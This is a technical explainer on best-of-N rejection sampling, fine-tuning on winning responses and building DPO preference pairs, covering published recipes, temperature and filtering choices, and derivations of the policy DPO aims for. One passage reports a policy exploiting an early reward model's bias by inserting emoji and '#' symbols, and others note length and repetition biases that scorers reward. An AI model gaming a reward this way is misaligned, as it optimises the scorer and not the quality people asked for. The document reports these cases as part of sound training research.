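Meta generated candidate responses with only the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the winning responses. The smaller models thus learn to imitate the larger model's Best-of-N distribution, which may contain better responses than they could generate themselves. Dong and colleagues tested this with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it learned from its own winning responses, and to 0.74 when it learned from those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

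*Marathoner* (2026) does the same for agents that work on long tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent frameworks, and the 40,820 successful attempts became training data for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Several reports use this step to transfer what one model learned through reinforcement learning to another model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) trains expert models with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics and code, then uses rejection sampling on the expert models' outputs to build fine-tuning data for the final model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fine-tunes between two stages of reinforcement learning, using about 600,000 reasoning examples selected from the first-stage model's outputs and about 200,000 non-reasoning examples.

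*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents, follows the same pattern with N = 4. A response must reach a threshold on the task's reward, and a language model rejects reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. The selection also favours questions on which the four samples agree. The developers used the resulting million or so examples, together with other data, to fine-tune the original pretrained checkpoint. They chose that checkpoint because the model trained with reinforcement learning produced too narrow a range of responses. They ran this cycle once before a second stage of reinforcement learning.

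Fine-tuning on the winning responses can also come earlier, as preparation for DPO or reinforcement learning. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tests whether this preparation is necessary. The full pipeline runs supervised fine-tuning, then fine-tuning on winners, then DPO. It raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 31.0% to 42.8%, while going straight to DPO reached only 37.1%. The shorter pipeline had only 7% fewer preference pairs, too few to explain the difference, but the longer pipeline includes more training, which may account for part of the gain. A model with 27 billion parameters scored 79.0% before either pipeline, 78.8% without the step, and 79.6% with the full pipeline. That model had little to gain from any of this training, so its results are weaker evidence about the step's value.

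Developers also use fine-tuning on winners as the only post-training for a task. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains weather-reporting agents, compares this fine-tuning alone, the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares fine-tuning on winners with GRPO.

The number of samples and the selection rule vary considerably. The table includes *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper on suggesting questions to chatbot users (*From Clicks to Preference*, 2025), and a paper on reordering lists of recommendations (*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, 2026).

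| Report | N | Judge | Responses kept per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | usually 10–30 | Reward model | The best one |
| *From Clicks to Preference* | 50 | Reward model | The three best distinct ones |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | 4 | Task reward and language model | Those that pass the filters |
| *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* | 8 | Verifier | The first one that passes |
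| *Beyond Reasoning* | 5 per round | Verifier | One correct response at random |

### Temperature, failed prompts, duplicates and length

The sampling temperature controls how varied the N responses are. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with N = 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward slightly, from 2.20 to 2.14, but made the trained model's responses more diverse. Increasing N to 32 at temperature 1.0 more than made up the lost reward. They suggest using the highest temperature that still gives sensible text and compensating with a larger N.

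The best sampling temperature can change during training, so Meta had to readjust it between rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. After RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. The temperature also affects what the policy learns, since the winning responses come from the Best-of-N distribution of the model at that temperature.

For some prompts, none of the N samples is good. A reward model still ranks one of them highest, and per-prompt selection trains the policy on it. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) avoids this by comparing the best sample with a baseline. It samples several chains of reasoning from a teacher model and keeps the best one only if it makes the correct recommendation more likely than the user's history alone does.

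A verifier leaves such prompts without a winner. With N = 8, *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* obtained winners for only 1,940 of 6,000 prompts, or 32%. The prompts that drop out are mostly hard ones. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one winner is $1-(1-p)^N$. At N = 8, this is over 99% for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 34% for one it gets right 5% of the time. Raising N to 64 increases the 34% to 96%.

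In the repeated version, a prompt that fails in one round can return in the next, as in *Beyond Reasoning*. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) leaves out prompts on which every sample fails, on the grounds that they are too far beyond the model's ability early in training. It also limits the number of prompts on which every sample succeeds, so most of its training data comes from prompts with mixed results.

Easy prompts can also dominate the training data because they produce more correct responses. If developers keep every correct response, a prompt with seven successes in eight attempts counts seven times as much as a prompt with one. *Zephyrus-R1* therefore keeps at most two correct responses per question. *From Clicks to Preference* removes duplicates after ranking, keeping the highest-scoring copy, and then takes the top three. This makes the training data more varied but moves the target away from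 the exact Best-of-N distribution, in which common winners appear more often.

Selection passes on the scorer's biases. A reward model that slightly favours long answers will pick longer winners, and in the repeated version the next round starts from a model that already writes longer answers. Dong and colleagues' model wrote responses about 8% longer after training with N = 8, but only 3% to 4% longer with N = 16 or 32, so stronger selection did not make the problem worse there. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave a translation a higher score when they repeated the sentence.

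Because sampling and training are separate, developers can inspect the winners and remove bad ones before fine-tuning. An early reward model in the RAFT experiments favoured emoji and the # symbol, and the policy soon began inserting them at random. Dong and colleagues noticed that the selected responses were becoming less diverse and fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected responses. *Zephyrus-R1* selects shorter responses when correct ones have equally few errors and turns. As a more general check, Lambert recommends fine-tuning a second model on randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. If the model trained on winners does no better, the reward model or the samples are not providing a useful signal.

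## Turning N samples into preference pairs for offline training

Fine-tuning on winners discards N − 1 of every N responses. A preference pair puts one of the losers to use, with no extra sampling or scoring. The procedure has four steps:

1. A fixed model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, generates N responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a language model acting as judge scores them.
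3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is either the lowest-scoring response (best-against-worst pairing) or a random one of the other N − 1 (best-against-random pairing).
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, normally with the model that generated the responses as the reference policy.

For the bread question, best-against-worst pairing matches D with C. Best-against-random pairing might match D with B, which is nearly as good as D.

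### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent large-scale example from a family of open Japanese language models. The developers trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and built a separate set of preference pairs for each from its own responses. Most of the prompts came from the supervised fine-tuning data. Each model generated four responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers instructed the judge to rate mainly the final answer, mark down repetition, and not penalise short reasoning.

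The developers paired the best response with the worst, and used a pair only if the chosen response scored above 6 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one. When several responses tied for lowest, they used up to two of them. Some invented scores show how this works:

| Scores of the four responses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 9, 7, 7, 4 | One: the 9 against the 4 |
| 8, 8, 5, 5 | Two: one of the 8s against each 5 |
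| 9, 9, 8, 8 | None, because the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 5, 3, 2 | None, because no response scores above 6 |

The minimum score removes prompts on which every response failed. The minimum gap removes pairs whose order might be due to noise in the judge's ratings. Another filter removes any pair in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits what DPO can learn from length alone. For safety prompts, the judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the developers required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1.

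About 154,600 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,100 for the larger one, and DPO ran for two epochs with $\beta = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues evaluated only the finished models, so their results don't show how much the pairs contributed.

Other recent recipes differ mainly in their filters. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses best-against-worst pairs to train models to write reports on alignment shifts. It takes five samples per prompt and keeps the pair only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. *BEACON* (2025) uses 16 samples and drops a prompt only if all 16 score the same.

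*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 preference pairs. For writing tasks, the developers sampled responses and paired them by reward-model score. For safety, they used a system prompt to make the model refuse and used the refusal as the chosen response. If none of the model's ordinary samples for a prompt was a refusal, selecting among them could not have provided one.

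### Choosing pairs by reward gap

An early version of this method, RS-DPO, used the reward gap itself to choose the pairs. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model and considered all 120 possible pairs. They kept a pair if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

The number $\tau$ rescales the gap, and $\eta$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a threshold of 0.85 requires a gap of about 1.73 points. The five bread answers would give three pairs: D over C, D over E, and B over C. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would give six pairs, with A chosen over C but rejected in favour of D.

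A prompt can therefore supply dozens of pairs if its scores are widely spread, or none if they are similar. The "rejection sampling" in the method's name refers to discarding pairs with small score gaps, not to fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses.

Khaki and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on two sets of prompts, from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and the WebGPT questions. GPT-4 judged the trained models on MT-Bench, which gives a rating out of 10, and on the original AlpacaEval, which gives a win rate against an older OpenAI model.

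| Training after SFT | Anthropic: MT-Bench | Anthropic: AlpacaEval | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| DPO, best against random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| DPO, best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
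| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.24 | 72.3% |

The WebGPT results in the table use a weaker reward model, trained only on WebGPT preferences. The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points, so many of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. On the Anthropic prompts, pairing each winner with a loser seems to have made a large difference, because fine-tuning on the same winners alone didn't improve the AlpacaEval score. On the WebGPT prompts, pairing gained only one or two points.

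RS-DPO had about three times as many pairs as the other methods on the Anthropic prompts, but Khaki and colleagues report that it still did best on MT-Bench when they cut its data to match theirs in size. The best threshold is less clear. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval score on the Anthropic prompts from 74.2% to 79.7%. On the WebGPT prompts, with the stronger reward model, the same change reduced the score from 74.9% to 67.6%.

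*Ada-RS* (2026) filters pairs in a similar way to teach a model when to reason at length before answering. It samples equal numbers of responses with the model's thinking mode on and off, scores them, and runs DPO on the pairs that pass the filter.

### Selection or the model's own data?

In the offline experiment by Bai and colleagues, pairing the best response with the worst raised the LC win rate from 22.5% to 26.0%. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The SFT model generated five responses to each prompt at temperature 0.8, and PairRM, a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, scored them.

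The new pairs also replaced UltraFeedback's responses with the model's own, so selection may not explain the whole gain. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the responses can matter by itself. A cleaner test would compare training on best-against-worst pairs with training on pairs drawn at random from the same five responses and labeled by PairRM. Bai and colleagues don't name the starting model for their comparison, so it is unclear how much either kind of training improved it.

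Khaki and colleagues' comparison with the dataset's own pairs has the same problem. Best-against-worst pairing beat those pairs on AlpacaEval by 7 points with the Anthropic prompts and by 4 with the WebGPT prompts. Khaki and colleagues attribute the advantage to both responses coming from the SFT model.

### The policy that DPO aims for

Suppose that we had unlimited pairs and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy would then minimise the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Then

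$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy gains probability, relative to the reference policy, where chosen responses are common and rejected ones rare.

To see why, take any two responses $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is a classification loss, and it is lowest when the predicted odds match the odds in the data:

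$$e^{\beta[\Delta_\pi(x,a) - \Delta_\pi(x,b)]} = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,/\,\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)\,/\,\pi_l(b)}$$

This holds for every $a$ and $b$ if $\beta\,\Delta_\pi(x,y)$ equals $\log \pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)$ plus a constant, which gives the theorem. The argument does not require the preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the same relation by taking the chosen responses from the reference policy and solving for the distribution of rejected responses that would lead DPO to a given target.

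Pan and colleagues note that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the solution is $\pi_w$. The derivation below extends this to Best-of-N with any $\beta$. The extension follows from their theorem but is not in their paper.

Assume again that individual responses are rare and that no two have the same score. The chosen response is the best of N, so $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, N q^{N-1}$, where $q$ is the reward quantile. The rejected response is a separate draw from the reference policy, so $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ratio is $N q^{N-1}$, and the theorem gives

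$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; q(y)^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

The best-of-M distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, q^{M-1}$. The two are identical when

$$M = 1 + \frac{N-1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, DPO's target is exactly best-of-N. But Pan and colleagues say practitioners often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and smaller values of $\beta$ sharply raise the N of the target. With N = 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is best-of-41. The table gives the KL divergence and win rate of several targets, using the formulas that Beirami and colleagues showed to be upper bounds.

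| N | β | DPO's target | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | best-of-5 | 0.81 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.5 | best-of-7 | 1.09 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.1 | best-of-11 | 1.49 | 0.917 |
| 5 | 0.1 | best-of-41 | 2.74 | 0.976 |
| 16 | 0.1 | best-of-151 | 4.02 | 0.993 |

DPO's target can exceed best-of-N because DPO extrapolates from the ranking in the data. Best-of-N solves an RLHF problem with reward $\log q$ and penalty weight $1/(N-1)$, and running DPO on its output multiplies that weight by $\beta$. For N = 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls from 1/4 to 1/40, the same as for best-of-41. The usual $\beta$ is therefore unsuitable for this kind of pair if the developer wants the policy only to imitate best-of-5.

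### Worst-of-N and shared batches push harder

Now suppose that the rejected response is the worst of N separate draws from the reference policy. By symmetry, its distribution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, N(1-q)^{N-1}$, and DPO's target becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{q(y)}{1-q(y)}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

With N = 5 and $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the odds of a response at quantile 0.9 against one at the median by about 10 if the rejected response in each training pair is an ordinary reference sample, and by 6,561 if it is the worst of five.

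Near the top of the ranking, $1-q$ approaches zero and the weight grows without limit. When $(N-1)/\beta$ is 1 or more, the weights integrate to infinity if $q$ is continuous, so no probability distribution fits the formula. For N = 5, this happens at any $\beta$ up to 4. A real model has a finite number of possible responses, so a solution exists, but it puts nearly all the probability on the best ones.

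These results assume that the two responses in a pair are independent, but actual recipes take both from the same N samples. When the rejected response is an independent reference sample, it scores higher than the best-of-N response in one of every N + 1 pairs, or one in six for N = 5, and those pairs train the policy in the wrong direction. These reversed pairs keep the target finite because they stop DPO from treating the ranking as certain.

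Within one batch, the chosen response never scores lower than the rejected one, so whenever D and B are paired, D is chosen. Under noisy Bradley-Terry labels, people would choose D 69% of the time, and the loss would be lowest when $\beta\,[\Delta_\pi(x,D) - \Delta_\pi(x,B)]$ reached 0.8. With D chosen every time, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. This applies to best-against-worst pairing, best-against-random pairing and RS-DPO. To get the best-of-M target, a developer would have to draw one extra response, use it as the rejected one, and keep the pair even when the extra response scored higher.

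IPO's squared loss avoids this runaway by aiming for a fixed gap, but selection can still concentrate an IPO policy on a few responses. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study pairs drawn independently from the same distribution, assuming that preferences follow a consistent ranking. They prove that, under some further conditions, shifting the draws towards better responses makes the trained policy separate the good responses more sharply. Comparisons among good responses do more to distinguish them than comparisons with bad responses, which almost any good response would win.

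### Why real runs stop short

With unlimited independent pairs, DPO would reach best-of-41, but real training sets are far smaller. A typical dataset has one or two pairs per prompt, and a long response rarely appears more than once. For any two responses, the data therefore show only that one won once, not the odds of it winning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss is evaluated only on the responses in the dataset, so any policy that matches the ideal solution on those responses is optimal, whatever it does on others.

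Pan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves a good response's probability unchanged if the response can't appear in the data. In an actual network, responses share parameters, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others. These changes are how a model can improve on prompts it has never seen, but the loss does not control them directly.

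The samples also contain few responses as good as the target. A best-of-41 response is at the 97.6th percentile on average, and the best of five samples reaches that level only about 11% of the time. To match best-of-41, the policy would have to learn from other prompts what distinguishes a response at that level from one at the 83rd percentile, the average for best-of-5.

Training also ends early. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model received about 1,200 updates, with a peak learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-7}$, and the Index SLM developers trained for only one epoch. Each pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two $\Delta$ terms, so the pair's influence fades as training separates its two responses. The sigmoid factor falls from 0.5 at $g = 0$ to about 0.05 at $\beta g = 3$, which corresponds to a gap of 6 nats with $\beta = 0.5$ and 30 nats with $\beta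 = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore sets a more distant target and keeps pairs influential for longer, so the stopping point matters more.

DPO's loss can fall without the model moving closer to the target. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that making the rejected response less likely is enough to lower the loss, even if the chosen response becomes no more likely. The probability taken from the rejected response may go to responses that are neither chosen nor rejected. *Ada-RS* adds an ordinary likelihood loss to DPO to stabilise training.

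The policy may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single-parameter policy that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. The untrained policy chooses each response equally often, for an average reward of 1.0. With one set of pair counts, DPO lowered the average to 0.895 and made the best response the least likely. When every pair appeared equally often, DPO raised the average to 1.17. The frequency of each pair affects the solution when the policy is limited in this way, though it would not in the ideal case with noisy Bradley-Terry labels. Pairing rules such as best-against-worst or a reward-gap threshold change these frequencies.

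## Choosing N and the rejected response

With best-against-worst pairing, drawing more samples gives a better chosen response but a worse rejected one. The recipe in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) draws only four samples per prompt, and RS-DPO draws 16. If only the quality of the chosen response mattered, developers with spare computing power should draw hundreds.

### When more samples stop helping

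Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were the instruction-tuned releases of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the other two were base models that the researchers fine-tuned on chat data. They drew from 5 to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and ran DPO on the best-against-worst pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also tried 2 and 400 samples. Its LC win rate was 23.8% before this training and changed as follows:

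| N | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate after DPO | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of samples from two to five improved the policy substantially, but with 60 samples it was worse than with five. None of the other models improved steadily either. The fine-tuned Llama model's results fluctuated, and Mistral's instruction-tuned model improved slightly before declining.

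To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected the highest-scoring one, the lowest-scoring one, and the five closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's scores. These seven positions give 21 possible pairings. They trained each of the four models on each pairing, producing 84 policies.

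Pairing a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$ usually worked best. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an LC win rate of 48.18%, about three points higher than the usual rule with five samples and five points higher than that rule with 200 samples. Pairs with a small gap did badly. For example, choosing $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu+\sigma$ reached only 34.63%. Even so, no pairing left a model worse than before DPO.

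A smaller set of runs with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern more fully:

| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | $\mu+2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize taking the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$, but when the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, any position from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean works almost equally well. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so each figure probably has a sampling error of one to two points. It is safer to conclude that the rejected response should be clearly worse than the chosen one, but not the very worst.

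### Why the very worst response is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked, but not the best policy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest grows from about 2.3 standard deviations with five samples to 5.9 with 400. They argue that the log-sigmoid in the DPO loss saturates at gaps this large, so the pairs stop providing a useful signal.

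Their derivation puts the reward model's scores inside the sigmoid, whereas the DPO loss contains only the policy's log-ratios. The argument therefore also has to assume that wide-gap pairs are easier for the policy to separate. The low training loss suggests that they are.

Saturation can't be the whole explanation. On a bell curve, the lowest of 200 scores averages about $2.7\sigma$ below the mean, not far from $\mu-2\sigma$. Yet replacing the lowest response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the LC win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%, while at 400 samples, moving the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the mean lowered the win rate by less than a point. Perhaps the lowest of several hundred samples is often obviously broken, such as cut off or off topic, and avoiding it teaches the model little about ordinary answers. *Rethinking DPO* suggests why a bad rejected response could do harm.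 The slope of $\log \pi$ is $1/\pi$, so the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected response as its probability falls, and that response can come to dominate training.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose selecting the chosen and rejected responses separately. The developer draws N responses and chooses the best, but rejects the worst of five picked at random. At N = 5 this is ordinary best-against-worst pairing. As N grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as bad as before. With this rule, performance rose from 5 samples to 200 for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Results also improved and then levelled off when a different reward model, Skywork, scored the responses.

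Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five samples as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. For a normal distribution, the worst of five averages about $\mu-1.2\sigma$, but the results above suggest that the difference hardly matters.

The benefit of heavy sampling looks smaller when compared with earlier published results. With 400 samples and a rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%. Earlier work reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, and 53.7% for SimPO, a related method that uses no reference policy. Xiao and colleagues' runs with five samples scored lower than that DPO result, so some of their gain may depend on the training setup. Scores on academic benchmarks barely changed between 5 and 200 samples.

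### Holding one side of the pair fixed

Pan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the chosen response matters most and the rejected one matters little. They started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and took prompts from UltraFeedback and the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five responses from a mixture of sources as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then fixed either the chosen or the rejected response and varied the other, averaging every result over three runs. The starting model's LC win rate was 12.7%.

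| Chosen over rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best over low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best over high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High over worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium over worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low over worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the LC win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. But a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so the table can't separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap.

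Pan and colleagues therefore ran another set of comparisons on UltraFeedback. With the average reward gap held nearly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the LC win rate by 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. With the chosen responses held fixed, widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the win rate by only 1.4 points. For a different set of chosen responses, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate by 0.8 points.

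Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses, without any rejected responses, reached 35.8%, almost as high as DPO on the best-over-worst pairs. In this setting, most of the improvement came from imitating good answers.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because "worst" means something different in each. Pan and colleagues rejected the worst of five responses, which is what Xiao and colleagues recommend. The damage in Xiao and colleagues' experiments came from rejecting the worst of 60 or more, and Pan and colleagues did not test samples that large.

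At the other end of the range, the results do differ. Pan and colleagues lost only 2.9 points on UltraFeedback by rejecting the second-best response, while Xiao and colleagues lost more than 20 by rejecting a response at $\mu+2\sigma$ instead of $\mu-2\sigma$.

The most likely reason is that the responses came from different sources. Pan and colleagues' best responses were far better than what their model could write, as the success of plain fine-tuning shows, so the model could gain a lot by copying them regardless of which responses were rejected. Xiao and colleagues sampled both responses from the model being trained. A model gains less from copying its own better responses, so the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more. A rejected response at $\mu+2\sigma$ is already better than about 98% of what the model writes, so DPO lowers the probability of some of the model's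 best responses. The studies also used different models, reward models and values of $\beta$.

In one experiment, Pan and colleagues put their model's own responses into 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs while keeping the average score of the chosen responses the same. This raised the LC win rate from 34.5% to about 39% when the chosen responses were the best available, but only from 25.8% to about 27.5% when they were worse. Neither study tested this explanation directly by varying the rejected response with both kinds of data.

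Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide some support for this explanation, using the same Tülu 3 starting model as Pan and colleagues. They took seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Performance after DPO rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, after which further improvement made little difference.

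In their most surprising result, training Tülu to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which has better chosen responses from much stronger models, gave 63.0. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well a model can perform after DPO.

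A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that DPO can push a model far beyond its training data. A Llama model normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one increased it to 81.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference, which was toward more headings.

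A positive gap did not always improve the model. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. Both chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. This may also explain the poor results from rejecting responses at $\mu+2\sigma$.

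When a model is trained on its own samples, this evidence favours choosing the best available response and rejecting an ordinary poor one. Which response is rejected matters less when the chosen responses come from a much better model.

### Margin and connectivity

Another way to study the effect of N is to ask what a reward model learns from the pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that two properties of the data determine how easily a reward model learns to rank responses.

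The margin between two responses is the difference between their scores under the target reward function, the function that training would recover from unlimited data. A reward model trained on limited data estimates the margin with some error. It still ranks the two responses correctly if the error is smaller than the margin, so wide margins make learning easier.

Connectivity describes which responses the data compare. Imagine a graph with a point for each response and a line between any two that appear together in a pair, drawn thicker the more often they do. If a response has only thin lines, the reward model can misjudge it badly without much effect on the training loss. A later paper by the same researchers, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, defines connectivity as

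$$\lambda = \min_{h}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(h(y)-h(y'))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(h(y)-h(y'))^2\big]}$$

Here $h$ is the difference between two reward functions that the model could represent, and can be read as a possible pattern of errors. The averages are over the training pairs and the pairs on which the reward model will be tested. A connectivity of 0.01 means that, for some pattern of errors, the average squared error is 100 times larger on the test pairs than on the training pairs, so a typical error is about 10 times larger. For a plain list of responses tested evenly, $\lambda$ is proportional to the graph's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how close a network is to splitting into separate pieces.

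The five bread answers make a graph small enough to work out by hand. They rank, from worst to best, C, E, A, B and D. Suppose the model writes each answer equally often, the developer pairs the best answer in each sample with the worst and discards pairs of identical answers, and the test covers all ten possible pairs evenly.

| N | Margin between D and B | Pairs that compare D with C | Pairs that include A | Connectivity |
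|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 42% | 13% | 0.31 |
| 16 | 14.6 | 94% | 0.06% | 0.0014 |

(The margins assume that the rejected answer comes from a separate batch, because they have no finite value when both answers come from the same one.)

With two samples, all ten pairs are equally common. With 16, nearly every pair consists of the best and worst answers, and A appears in about one in 1,800 pairs. A reward model trained on this data would learn that D beats C but would get almost no evidence about whether A is better than E.

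*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* proves that margins grow roughly in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially. The graph approaches a star centred on the best response with best-against-random pairing, and a single line between the best and worst responses with best-against-worst pairing. When the rejected response is drawn independently, the error term in the paper's accuracy bound is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$. If we apply this bound loosely to the bread answers, $N^2\lambda$ is 4 for two samples, 7.9 for five and 0.36 for 16, so five would be the best of the three.

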